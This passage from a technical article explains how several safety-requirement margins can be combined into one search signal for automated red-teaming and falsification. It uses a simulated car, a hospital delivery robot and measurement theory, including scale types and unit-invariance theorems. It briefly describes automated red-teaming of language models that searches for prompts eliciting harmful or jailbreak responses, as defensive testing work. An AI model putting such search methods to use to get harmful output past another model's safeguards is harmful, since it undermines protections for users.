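# Combining different safety constraints into one search signal for automated red-teaming

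## Searching for violations of several safety requirements at once

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before they do damage. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as quoted by VentureBeat, defines it as organized testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with its developers. People first did this by hand, and many still do. In automated red-teaming, a program does the searching and can run far more tests than a human team. Engineers who build cars, aircraft and robots use a closely related method called falsification, in which a program searches for an input that makes a cyber-physical system (software in control of physical machinery) violate a formally written requirement.

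A program that searches for safety violations usually optimizes a number. With a single requirement, the number is fairly easy to choose, because the distance from the limit often works. But most systems have several requirements, and engineers measure them in metres, degrees, grades or as a yes or no. Someone has to decide how to combine these measurements before the program can rank tests, and that decision affects which failures the program finds.

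### The red-teaming loop

The loop proposes a test, runs the system on it, scores the result, and uses the score to propose the next test. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply it to a simulated car with an automatic transmission, whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. A language model proposes ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, spread over a 50-second drive. A simulator runs the drive, and a monitor subtracts the peak speed in the first 20 seconds from 120. If the result is negative, the search has found a violation and stops. Otherwise, the test and its score go into the next prompt, which holds the ten most recent attempts.

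In one of their examples, the throttle is fully open at the first three control points and closed afterwards. The car reaches about 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the test scores +0.42, a near miss. It passes 120 shortly afterwards, but the requirement no longer applies by then. Full throttle throughout brings the speed to 120.2 in time and scores −0.21.

Red-teaming of language models follows the same cycle. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a model trained to attack other models, sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as a search for the prompt with the highest expected harm. It uses expected harm because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

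If the monitor in the car example returned only "pass" or "fail", the near miss at 119.6 would get the same result as a drive in which the car stayed parked. Every test would score the same until the first failure, so a search with no other information would be sampling blindly. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) notes that random sampling becomes inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare, and that a graded measure of safety can steer the search towards less safe behaviour. Software testers call this problem a plateau, a region where no small change to a test alters its score. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), which analyses 7,029 program branches, traces many plateaus to yes/no conditions in the code and finds that any information that can guide the search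 helps it.

Guided search also finds violations more efficiently than random sampling. In *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026), 26.3% of the tests generated by a guided search failed on one model, compared with 9.9% for random search. On the most robust of the three models, the rates were 10.4% and 1.5%. For one of the car benchmark's requirements, random sampling needed 251 simulations on average to find a violation, while the best competing tool needed about six.

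These comparisons can't show how much of the gain comes from grading, because they test whole methods, which differ from random sampling in more than their scores. For example, random sampling never broke the speed limit of 120 in ten runs, while the language model of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues broke it on its first attempt in every run, before it had received any score. The model had been given the names of the signals and the text of the requirement, which were evidently enough for it to infer that full throttle makes a car go fast.

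A search guided by a graded score can also miss failures. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) calls the usual score a heuristic because a search that accepts only improvements may settle in a local optimum, where no small change lowers the score further even though a failure exists elsewhere. Practical tools therefore add some random exploration.

### Margins and how they combine

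The score in the car example is a margin, the signed distance between a measurement and the limit that a requirement sets. For an upper limit, the margin is the limit minus the measurement, and for a lower limit, it is the measurement minus the limit. The system meets the requirement when the margin is positive and violates it when the margin is negative, so the search tries to lower the margin. When the margin is exactly zero, the measurement equals the limit, and whether the system meets the requirement depends on whether the limit is worded as "at most" or "less than".

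Work on language models often maximizes a score instead of minimizing one. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores vulnerability from 0 to 1 in each of six threat categories and maximizes the weighted total. Flipping the sign of such a score gives a quantity to minimize, but zero marks the border between safe and unsafe only if the score is subtracted from a threshold.

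Many requirements have parts, and most extend over time. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, and it includes rules for computing the margin of a whole requirement from the margins of its parts. The literature calls the result robustness. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the standard definition, which comes down to five rules:

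| Form of the requirement | Margin of the whole |
|---|---|
| P and Q | the smaller of the two margins |
| P or Q | the larger of the two margins |
| always P, during some period | the lowest margin of P in that period |
| eventually P, during some period | the highest margin of P in that period |
| not P | the margin of P with its sign changed |

The minimum suits "and" because violating one part violates the whole requirement. "Always" also takes a minimum because it joins the conditions at every moment with "and". Tumova and colleagues give the example of a robot that must stay within range of a wifi router, where the margin comes from the point on the route farthest from the router. The maximum for "or" follows from the rules for "and" and "not". "P or Q" means the same as "not (not P and not Q)", so if the margins of P and Q are p and q, the margin of "P or Q" is −min(−p, −q) = max(p,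 q).

Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation that uses several rules at once. Two aircraft must never be both less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The margin at each moment is the larger of two numbers, the horizontal gap minus 500 and the vertical gap minus 100. Aircraft 300 feet apart horizontally and 160 feet apart vertically score −200 and +60, so the margin is +60 and the vertical gap alone keeps them safe. The margin for the whole flight is the lowest margin at any moment.

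Researchers have also proposed versions of robustness that replace the minimum and maximum with averages or smooth approximations.

### A delivery robot with four requirements

A robot that carries medicines and meals around a hospital and talks to the people it meets might have four safety requirements. It must keep at least 0.50 m away from people, and its motor must not get hotter than 80 °C. A judge, here a language model, grades what the robot says from 1 (harmless) to 5 (worst), and no grade may be above 2. Finally, the robot must not disclose a patient's record.

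Each test is a simulated round through the wards. Under the rule for "always", each requirement is scored at its worst moment in the round, using the closest approach to a person, the highest motor temperature and the worst grade. The table shows four tests, with the margins in brackets, each in its own unit.

| Test | Clearance (at least 0.50 m) | Motor (at most 80 °C) | Speech grade (at most 2) | Record disclosed | Result |
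|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 m (+0.10) | 50 °C (+30) | 1 (+1) | no | meets all four |
| B | 1.50 m (+1.00) | 78 °C (+2) | 2 (0) | no | meets all four |
| C | 0.45 m (−0.05) | 40 °C (+40) | 1 (+1) | no | violates clearance |
| D | 1.20 m (+0.70) | 55 °C (+25) | 4 (−2) | no | violates speech |

The table gives no margin for disclosing a record because the robot either discloses one or doesn't, and none of the four tests shows how close it came. The speech margins are also unreliable, since subtracting one grade from another assumes that all steps of the scale are equal, which they may not be.

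### Any failure or a joint failure

"The robot is safe" here means that all four requirements hold, so a single violation makes it false. Tests C and D each violate one requirement and satisfy the other three. *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2022) expresses this in STL terms. The robustness of the combined requirement is the minimum of the separate margins, and searching for any failure means trying to push that minimum below zero.

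A search for a joint failure looks for a test that violates several requirements together. For instance, an engineer might ask whether the robot could ever crowd a patient while its motor is overheating. All the relevant margins must be negative in such a test, so the search tries to push their maximum below zero. Neither C nor D would count as a joint failure. For clearance and motor temperature, C's maximum is +40 because the motor is cool, even though the robot has come too close to someone.

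The same logic applies in reverse when a search tries to make several desirable conditions hold at once. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) looks for a way to drive a car so that it reaches third gear while neither the engine speed nor the road speed gets too high. The values measuring these three conditions must all be positive at the same time, which tends to be hard when the conditions conflict. In *TESTNAV* (2026), a study of robustness testing, some of the comparison searches score each test by the smaller of two values, the damage to the system's performance and the faithfulness of the altered input, so a test scores well only if both are large. Whether a minimum finds single failures or coincidences therefore depends on whether the search minimizes or maximizes it, so it helps to check the sign convention before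 borrowing a formula from another paper.

For most safety testing, it makes sense to search for violations of any single requirement. A search for joint violations would discard C and D, even though a hospital would want to know about both.

### Four demands on a search signal

The search signal is the single number that the search minimizes. It should meet four demands, which pull against one another.

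The first is soundness, which means the signal is negative only if the system violates some requirement and positive only if it meets all of them. The minimum of the margins is sound whatever the units, but their sum is not. Test C would score −0.05 + 40 + 1 = 40.95, which is positive even though the robot came too close to a person. In *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) treat soundness as a theorem that a new definition of robustness has to satisfy, and they state one for their logic, which is more expressive than STL.

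A signal must also guide the search before any violation has occurred. The negative of the number of violated requirements is sound, because it is never positive and is negative only when a requirement is violated. But it is zero for both A and B, even though B's motor is two degrees from its limit. Guidance is hardest to provide for the patient record, because the requirement itself gives no measure of how close it is to being violated.

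The combined score should also not depend on arbitrary units. If we take the minimum of the margins in the table, C scores −0.05 and D scores −2, so D looks like the worse failure. If we measure clearance in millimetres instead, C scores −50 and D still scores −2, so the order reverses even though nothing about the robot has changed. Chalupa and colleagues point out that robustness has no direct physical interpretation when a formula compares quantities in different units, and that standard STL has the same limitation. Corso and colleagues add that variables with larger numbers can dominate the result, and experiments with mismatched units confirm this.

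The last demand is that the search be able to find violations of all the requirements. In test A the minimum is 0.10, and it comes from clearance. If the motor heats from 50 °C to 79 °C, its margin shrinks from 30 to 1, but the minimum stays at 0.10. This is masking, where one requirement sets the combined value and hides changes in the others. A search that follows the minimum from here is rewarded for steering the robot closer to people but not for working its motor harder. Peltomäki and Porres warn that masking can persist even after appropriate scaling. They also observe that running the system is often slow while computing the margins is fast. All the margins are therefore available after each run with little extra computation, and a search that keeps only the minimum discards the rest.

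Wei and colleagues require the set of tests as a whole to cover a minimum share of the six threat categories, counting a category as covered if at least one prompt in it scores above a detection threshold. Without such a condition, a search could look productive by finding many variants of the same jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) while missing whole categories.

### The signal, the verdict and the report

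A red-teaming project needs numbers to steer the search, to decide whether a test is a failure, and to report what the search found, and these numbers can be different. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues steer by robustness and count a test as a failure when robustness falls below zero. They report how many of ten runs succeeded and how many simulations the successful runs took. Diao and colleagues steer with a trained model that scores each prompt from 0 to 6 and sends weak prompts back for rewriting. They use a different model to label each response safe or unsafe, and they report the share of prompts that drew an unsafe response.

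The separation gives the designer of a search signal some freedom. Test C fails because 0.45 is less than 0.50, and rescaling or reweighting the signal doesn't change that as long as each requirement is checked directly after each run. An unsound signal then can't produce a false verdict, but it can still draw the search away from tests that would have failed.

*Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) notes that falsification tools have traditionally stopped at the first failing test, because one is enough to show that a requirement does not hold. With the robot's combined requirement, a search that stops this way could end at test C and miss the speech in test D. Reporting the violations found and the effort spent for each requirement would at least show this gap in coverage.

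Failure rates from a guided search also need careful interpretation because the search is designed to find failures. The 26.3% in the laptop study applies to the tests the search chose, and it is very weak evidence of how often the software would fail in an ordinary week at the refurbishing plant. Corso and colleagues distinguish falsification from estimating how likely a system is to fail, which requires a model of how often each situation arises in real use.

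## What kind of number each margin is, and what may be done with it

Switching from metres to millimetres reversed the order of tests C and D under the minimum, although the robot had not changed. Whether a calculation can go wrong like this depends on what its numbers represent. A clearance of 1.2 m is twice a clearance of 0.6 m, but a motor at 80 °C is not twice as hot as one at 40 °C. Nobody has shown that a speech grade of 4 is twice as bad as a grade of 2 either. Measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent things, provides a classification of these cases and the comparisons each one supports.

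### Scale types and admissible transformations

The psychologist S. S. Stevens published the usual classification of measurement scales in 1946. According to *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (Williams, 2021), he was responding to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that had long argued over whether sensations could be measured. He defined measurement very broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and classified scales by how freely the numbers can be changed without losing information. The changes that lose no information are a scale's admissible transformations, and they determine its type. Stevens listed four types, and *Measurement of Pollution* (Roberts, 2009) also lists an absolute scale for counts.

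| Scale type | Changes that lose no information | Example | What the numbers support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any relabelling that keeps different things distinct | numbers on football shirts | same or different |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals | larger or smaller |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant | temperature in °C or °F | comparing differences |
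| Ratio | multiplying by a positive constant | length, mass | comparing ratios |
| Absolute | none | counts | the number itself |

The type of number depends on what someone can establish about the things being measured. In Williams's example of a mercury thermometer, if mercury expands evenly with heat, a person can use a ruler to check whether the step from freezer to fridge is larger than the step from fridge to living room, so differences in temperature can be compared. There is no similar way to compare the steps between answers on a questionnaire that runs from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied", and adding up the answers to several questions doesn't provide one.

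*Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) defines a statement that uses numbers as meaningful if admissible transformations of its scales, each chosen independently, never change whether it is true. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" is not meaningful, because it is true of 80 °F and 40 °F but false when the same temperatures are written as 26.67 °C and 4.44 °C. "I weigh 1000 times what I did a year ago" is meaningful, because it is false in kilograms, pounds and every other unit. A meaningful statement therefore need not be true or useful.

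### The robot's measurements and other red-team scores

The robot's clearance is on a ratio scale, because zero clearance means contact whatever the unit of length. Its motor temperature in °C is on an interval scale, because zero on that scale is a convention. Temperature in kelvin is on a ratio scale, because it is measured from absolute zero.

The speech grades, like most grades that judges give in language-model red-teaming, are ordinal unless someone shows that the steps between them are equal. This matters when they are averaged. Roberts gives the example of machines that experts rate for loudness from 1 to 5. One group of machines gets 5, 3 and 1, an average of 3, and another gets 4, 4 and 2, an average of 3.33. If the labels 1 to 5 are replaced with 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100, which keeps their order, the averages become 65 and 63.33, so the first group now ranks as louder. If the ratings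 were a judge's grades for two jailbreaks, each tried three times, the choice of labels would decide which jailbreak looked more dangerous. The medians of the two groups are 3 and 4, and the second group's median stays higher under any relabelling that keeps the order.

A classifier's probability of harm is harder to place in Stevens's scheme of scale types. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) ask where the scheme fits percentages and other fractions, which are bounded at both ends and can't be shifted by a constant without changing their meaning. If the classifier is well calibrated, so that 90% of the outputs it scores at 0.9 are harmful, its scores are close to an absolute scale. Without calibration, only their order is safe to use.

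Even when probabilities are calibrated, a search can measure progress either in probability or in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The steps from 0.001 to 0.010 and from 0.400 to 0.409 are equal in probability, but the first is about sixty times larger in log-odds. A search that uses log-odds therefore gives far more credit for early progress on prompts that look almost certainly harmless.

The check for a disclosed record has two outcomes, and any two numbers can represent them as long as the better outcome gets the higher one. The choice of numbers still affects a combined score. Suppose an engineer codes "not disclosed" as +0.05 and "disclosed" as −0.05, and takes the minimum of this code and the raw clearance and motor margins. Tests A and B then both score 0.05, as does every other test that has no disclosure and has clearance and motor margins of at least 0.05, so the search is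 back on a plateau.

### What subtracting the limit changes

A margin is a difference between a measurement and a limit, and the subtraction can change the scale type. Let x be the motor temperature and L its limit. Switching to another interval scale turns x into αx + β and L into αL + β, where α is positive. The new margin is

(αL + β) − (αx + β) = α(L − x).

The constant β cancels, so the margin is zero at the limit in either unit. Only the unit is arbitrary, so the margin is on a ratio scale even though the temperature was not. Test A's motor margin is 30 in °C and 54 in °F, and B's is 2 in °C and 3.6 in °F. A's margin is fifteen times B's in both units.

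Subtraction gives less information for the speech grades, because relabeling them changes the sizes of the margins and preserves only their signs and order. With the original labels, the margins for grades 1 to 5 are +1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. With the labels from the loudness example, they are +10, 0, −25, −35 and −60.

An admissible transformation never changes the sign of these margins, provided that the limit and the measurement go through the same transformation. The minimum is therefore sound even if the margins don't share a scale. If the minimum of the robot's margins is below zero in one set of units, it is below zero in all of them. But the search can't tell from signs alone which of two passing tests is closer to failure, or which of two failures is worse.

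### Two rankings that depend on the units

This comparison of A and B covers only clearance and motor temperature, not speech or the patient record. A has margins of 0.10 m and 30 °C, and B has margins of 1.00 m and 2 °C. A lower score means closer to failure.

| Rule | A, in metres | B, in metres | A, in centimetres | B, in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10 | 2 |
| Sum | 30.10 | 3.00 | 40 | 102 |
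| Product | 3 | 2 | 300 | 200 |

In metres, the minimum ranks A as nearer to failure and the sum ranks B as nearer. In centimetres, both rankings reverse. Only the product gives the same order in both units.

Dividing each margin by its limit removes the unit, but the resulting fraction is meaningful only if the original measurement was on a ratio scale. Clearance meets this condition, so its fraction is 0.20 whether it is calculated as 0.10/0.50 or 10/50. Temperature in Celsius does not. For the motor in test A, the fraction is 30/80 = 0.375 in Celsius, which makes clearance the tighter requirement. In kelvin the margin is still 30 but the limit is 353.15, so the fraction is 0.085 and the motor is tighter. The results differ because the margin has a fixed zero, while the limit depends on where the temperature scale starts.

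Dividing by a measured reference can introduce a different arbitrary choice, the choice of reference. Roberts takes an example from computer science in which three systems, R, M and Z, have scores on five benchmarks. If we divide every score by R's and average the results, Z has the highest average, at 1.07, against 1.01 for M and 1.00 for R. If we divide by M's scores instead, R is highest, at 1.32, against 1.08 for Z and 1.00 for M. R has the highest geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five ratios) in both cases.

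### What the theorems allow

The product is stable in these examples for a general reason. Measurement theorists and economists have worked out which combining rules give the same ranking whatever units each quantity is measured in. The economists studied how to rank social states when each person's welfare has its own scale. If we replace people with requirements and welfare with margins, their "social welfare ordering" becomes a ranking of tests from least to most safe, which any search signal produces.

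Suppose first that all margins are positive and that each has its own free unit. Roberts reports a theorem that R. Duncan Luce proved in 1964. If a combining function is continuous and gives positive values, and if changing the units of its inputs only ever changes the unit of its output, then it must be a product of powers,

F(a₁, …, aₙ) = λ · a₁^c₁ · a₂^c₂ · … · aₙ^cₙ.

Aczél and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, add the conditions that the function treats all inputs alike and returns *a* whenever every input equals *a*, which leaves only the geometric mean. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, derive a product of powers from conditions on the ranking alone, namely continuity and the weak Pareto principle. For margins, this principle means that one test ranks as safer than another if all its margins are larger.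 Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, apply the social-choice approach to environmental indices.

The result is easier to see on logarithmic axes, where a change of unit shifts every test by the same distance in the same direction. A continuous ranking stays the same under every such shift only if its contours (the sets of equally ranked tests) are straight and parallel. Along a straight contour on logarithmic axes, a product of powers of the margins is constant.

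The theorem does not determine the exponents. With equal exponents, B is nearer to failure than A. If we square the clearance margin before multiplying, A scores 0.3 and B scores 2, so A is nearer. Both orderings hold whatever units we use, so someone still has to decide how much halving one margin should count relative to halving another.

A red-teaming search tries to push margins below zero, where their product no longer works as a score. A round that misses the clearance limit by 0.05 m and the motor limit by 10 °C would score (−0.05) × (−10) = +0.5, a positive score for a double failure. Weymark and Tsui show that no other formula fixes this. If a ranking covers all combinations of positive and negative margins, is continuous, satisfies weak Pareto and stays the same when the margins' units are changed independently, it is "strongly dictatorial", meaning that one requirement alone determines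 the whole order.

*Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof, whose central step works with just two requirements. We write each test as a pair (clearance margin, motor margin). If we want to find any failure, a test that violates either requirement must rank below (0, 0), a test exactly at both limits. Continuity then guarantees that a small enough violation of one requirement ranks above a given larger violation of the other. We can therefore find three tests, such as E = (0, −1), F = (−0.1, 0) and G = (0, −0.01), ranked from worst to best. For example, the minimum of the two margins gives them scores of −1, −0.1 and −0.01.

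If we express temperature in a unit a hundred times larger, E becomes (0, −0.01), while F stays the same because its motor margin is zero. If units don't matter, E still ranks below F. But this contradicts the earlier ranking, because E now has the numbers that G had when it ranked above F.

A mirror-image argument rules out rankings, like the one the maximum gives, in which meeting either requirement is enough to rank a test above (0, 0). So the sign of one particular requirement's margin must decide how a test ranks against (0, 0). The rest of the proof shrinks the other margins towards zero by changing their units, and continuity then implies that they have no influence.

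For the robot, such a signal could depend on clearance and ignore motor temperature. A test with 0.60 m of clearance and the motor at 150 °C would then count as safer than test C, in which the motor was cool but the robot came within 0.45 m of someone. Strong Pareto, a stricter principle, rules out this signal because it also requires a test to rank as safer when one margin is larger and none is smaller. Weymark and Tsui find that no continuous, unit-free ranking of positive and negative margins satisfies strong Pareto. Without the continuity requirement, we could rank tests by clearance and use motor temperature only to break exact ties, but this would help little because exact ties between measured distances are rare.

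If the zeros are arbitrary as well as the units, a ranking must stay the same under more transformations, so fewer rankings qualify. Nebel notes that the dictatorship results for separate interval scales and separate ordinal scales follow directly from the one for ratio scales. The economist Amartya Sen proved an early result of this kind by extending Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to utilities on separate interval scales. Subtracting the limit fixes the zeros, but the theorem for ratio scales shows that this isn't enough to avoid dictatorship.

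Sums of margins can be meaningfully compared when the margins share a unit. Suppose the robot also had a limit on its battery temperature, in °C like the motor's. Changing the unit would then multiply both margins by the same constant, so it would not change which test has the larger sum. Roberts reports that for interval scales with the same unit and independent zeros, the only possible combining functions are weighted sums plus a constant, provided the output is also on an interval scale. Moving one input's zero adds the same amount to every test's total, so the tests stay in the same order.

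The minimum needs a different kind of comparability. Suppose the levels of the margins are comparable across requirements, so that "this clearance is more worrying than that motor temperature" is either true or false, but their sizes mean nothing. The admissible transformations then apply the same increasing function to every margin. They don't change how the minimum ranks tests, because the lowest margin in each test stays the lowest and the order of two tests' lowest margins stays the same. They also preserve the rankings given by the maximum and by leximin, which compares the lowest margins, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on.

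A standard result in social choice theory shows that a ranking that is also continuous, satisfies weak Pareto and treats all requirements alike must follow the margin at one fixed position, such as the lowest or the second lowest. When only order counts, no amount of one margin can make up for another. The result doesn't apply to leximin because leximin isn't continuous.

### Comparability as a judgement

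The measurements alone don't provide comparable levels or a shared unit. Comparing tests A and B under the minimum depends on whether 10 cm of spare clearance is more or less worrying than 2 °C of spare motor temperature. An engineer who knows how quickly the motor heats up and how patients move about a ward might be able to judge this, but the sensor readings alone aren't enough. If we take the minimum of the raw numbers, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. One degree is treated as equal to one metre if clearance is recorded in metres, but to one centimetre if it is recorded in centimetres.

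The combined score need not depend on units once someone has judged how the margins compare. Suppose the hospital's engineers decide that 10 cm of clearance is worth as much as 20 °C of motor temperature. They divide each margin by the matching constant, 10 cm or 20 °C. A then scores 1, the smaller of 1 and 1.5, and B scores 0.1, the smaller of 10 and 0.1, so B is nearer to failure. The scores are the same in metres and inches as long as the engineers convert the constants along with the margins.

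This doesn't contradict the theorems, which cover rules that apply one fixed formula to bare numbers. Nebel notes that he and others have questioned whether a measurement's scale type always justifies requiring that kind of invariance. Chalupa and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for robustness. They would normalize signals and thresholds using known operating bounds, so the judgement lies in choosing those bounds.

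Early studies of air pollution show how much such a judgement can matter. Roberts describes an index from the early 1970s that added up the mass of all pollutants. Carbon monoxide made up more than half of the total. Another index divided each pollutant's mass by a level with known adverse effects. Carbon monoxide's share then fell to just over 2%, because it is much less harmful than the same mass of nitrogen oxides. Both figures are meaningful in the technical sense, since every mass is in the same unit. They differ because the second index depends on a judgement about harm. Similarly, measuring the motor and the battery in °C doesn't establish that one degree matters equally for both.

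Replacing margins with ranks removes the units but still involves a judgement about how the margins compare. With Borda's count, the engineers could rank all tests by clearance, rank them again by motor temperature, and add up points for each place. This treats one place in the clearance ranking as equal to one place in the motor ranking. The outcome also depends on which other tests are in the pool. *Step 6* (Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna, 2019), a set of European Commission training slides, gives an example in which four options score 13, 12, 11 and 6 points on seven criteria. Removing the last option reverses the order of the other three, so the option that was third wins with 8 points and the former winner comes last with 6.

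### The dispute over Stevens's rules

Stevens also held that a scale's type decides which statistics are permissible, so strictly speaking nobody should average ordinal data. Many statisticians rejected this. Gaito (1980), in *Measurement Scales and Statistics*, wrote that he knew of no mathematical statistician who agreed with it.

*On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953) makes the most famous objection through a parable. A retired professor sells shirt numbers from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that theirs are too low, and the professor hears that someone has tampered with the machine. A statistician finds that all the numbers put into the machine average 54.3, with a standard deviation of 16.0, while the 1,600 that the freshmen bought average 50.3. He calculates that random draws would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The professor protests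 that shirt numbers are only labels and that nobody can add them. The statistician replies, "The numbers don't know that." The professor then draws more than a billion random samples, and only two have averages as far from the overall average as the freshmen's.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, argue that the story is consistent with Stevens's principle. The numbers are labels when they identify players, but the statistician's question is about the machine. The average indicates how far the machine is biased towards low or high numbers, and they argue that this bias is on an interval scale. They also point out that the test would miss other kinds of tampering, such as removing the numbers from 1 to 30 and from 70 to 99, which would leave the expected average unchanged. Their reply preserves Stevens's principle but concedes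 part of Lord's point, because it makes the scale type depend on the question someone is asking.

Other objections are more practical. Velleman and Wilkinson argue that the forbidden statistics have often led to useful results. They cite the statistician John Tukey, who warned that strict scale types force analysts to treat data as merely ordinal when it falls slightly short of an interval scale. A judge's grades may well be like this, with steps that are only somewhat uneven. Williams adds that a researcher who codes four answers as 1, 2, 3 and 4 may not care whether her result would survive recoding them as 0, 1, 1000 and 1002. Stevens himself admitted that averaging ordinal data often "leads to fruitful results".

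The argument continues in computing. Moffat (2023) describes it among researchers who evaluate search engines, some of whom hold that measurement is sound only if the possible scores are evenly spaced.

### Whether a heuristic search needs meaningfulness

A search signal is a heuristic for picking the next test, not a description of the robot. A separate check of each requirement determines what counts as a failure. The units can also be fixed. Marchant quotes a remark by Roberts that a statement about measurement should either specify its scale or be true on every scale. "A has a lower minimum than B, with clearance in metres and temperature in °C" specifies its scales, and anyone can verify it. A search with stated units is reproducible, and nothing in measurement theory rules it out.

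The psychologist Louis Guttman, whom Velleman and Wilkinson also cite, would probably have agreed. He wrote that "permission is not required in data analysis" and that analysts need a loss function, a number to minimize that expresses what they care about. A search signal is such a function. But his argument assumes that somebody chose the function deliberately. If a simulator logs distances in millimetres instead of metres, a raw sum gives clearance a thousand times more influence, even though nobody decided that it should. The meaningfulness test can help diagnose this problem. If changing a unit changes how the signal ranks the tests, the signal contains a comparison between requirements, and the engineer should find out whether anyone chose it.

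How much the signal's own scale matters depends on what the search does with it. Roberts gives two examples from route planning. In the first, a direct road from x to z has length 15, and a detour through y has two legs of 2 and 4, so the detour is shorter. If the numbers are only on an interval scale, we may multiply them by 3 and add 100. The direct road then becomes 145 and the detour 106 + 112 = 218, so the direct road is now shorter. In the second, the shortest network that connects all the points stays the same under any change that preserves order, because an algorithm can find it just by comparing the lengths of the roads.

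Search methods also differ in what information they use from the scores. A method that only keeps the lower-scoring of two tests uses just their order, so with a single requirement it can safely use even a judge's ordinal grades. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse test, with a probability that depends on how much worse it is, so the size of the difference matters too. Neither method can correct a bad comparison between requirements, because the comparison is already part of the signal.

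Stevens's appeal to fruitful results is also weaker for red-teaming than for psychology. A search guided by clearance can find hundreds of collisions and near-collisions without ever overheating the motor. Its failure count would look just as fruitful if the choice of units had left the motor's margin with no effect on the search.

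## Putting the margins on a common scale

The hospital's engineers divided clearance margins by 10 cm and motor margins by 20 °C, which is an example of normalization. Margins can be rescaled in many other ways, and each treats a certain amount of one margin as equal to a certain amount of another, even if no one intended it.

The table lists nine methods. In the formulas, m is a test's margin, L is the limit, and R and s are chosen constants. The minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation (SD) come from a reference set of tests, usually all the tests run so far.

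| Method | Formula | Scale the measurement needs | Reference set | Score at the limit | What counts as equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the limit | m / L | ratio | the limit | 0 | equal percentages of the limit |
| Fixed range | m / R | interval | a declared operating range | 0 | equal shares of the range |
| Min-max | (m − min) / (max − min) | interval | tests so far | varies with the tests | the gaps between lowest and highest margin |
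| Z-score | (m − mean) / SD | interval | tests so far | varies with the tests | one standard deviation |
| Vector | m / √(sum of all m²) | interval | tests so far | 0 | the typical (root-mean-square) margins |
| Quantile | share of tests with a lower margin | ordinal | tests so far, or a fixed sample | the share of violations | equal rarity |
| Saturating curve | tanh(m / s) | interval | the constant s | 0 | equal multiples of s |
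| Harm or value function | v(m), set by experts | any | the experts' judgement | 0, if the experts put it there | outcomes judged equally bad |
| Probability of violation | P(m < 0) | any | repeated runs | about 0.5, if the noise is symmetric | equal chances of a violation |

Dividing each margin by a positive constant keeps zero at the limit, so a negative score still means a violation. Subtracting the lowest margin or the mean moves the zero, so the sign of the score no longer shows whether the system violated the constraint.

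### Constants fixed before the search

Dividing by the limit is convenient because the requirement already states it. This method treats a 10% miss as equally serious for every requirement. As the Celsius and kelvin figures for the motor showed, the result is arbitrary unless the measurement has a true zero. A limit of zero, such as "drop no medicines", makes the division impossible. A negative limit reverses the sign, so a freezer that must stay at or below −20 °C would get negative scores whenever it was safe.

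The range of possible scores also differs between upper and lower limits. For a quantity that can't be negative, the score is at most 1 under an upper limit and at least −1 under a lower limit. A robot that touches a patient scores −1 for clearance, while a robot carrying three times its permitted load scores −2 for load.

Dividing each margin by a fixed operating range avoids the problem of the true zero, because both the margin and the range are differences. Suppose the engineers decide that clearance margins up to 2 m matter in a hospital ward. For the motor, they choose a range of 60 °C, because the motor starts each round at about 20 °C and may reach 80 °C.

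| Test | Clearance margin / 2 m | Motor margin / 60 °C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.033 |
| C | −0.025 | 0.667 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.417 |

With these ranges, 1 cm of clearance is equivalent to 0.3 °C. A's spare 10 cm is then equivalent to 3 °C, while B has only 2 °C to spare, so taking the minimum ranks B as nearer to failure. A would rank as nearer if the clearance range were larger than 3 m, so an engineer who copies a range of 5 m from the distance sensor's data sheet would reverse the order, probably without noticing.

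The same constant also sets the scale for violations, and it may not suit them. Clearance can't go below zero, so a collision with a patient gets the worst possible clearance score, −0.50/2 = −0.25. A motor at 140 °C scores −1, which makes it look four times as bad as the collision.

### Ranges inside a logical formula

A requirement with several parts has several ranges, and it isn't obvious which one to divide the overall margin by. Peltomäki and Porres (2025) propose an answer for signal temporal logic in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*. Their tool trains one neural network to predict the robustness of a test and another to generate tests whose predicted robustness is close to zero. The tool scales robustness to between 0 and 1 because neural networks often learn faster from normalized numbers.

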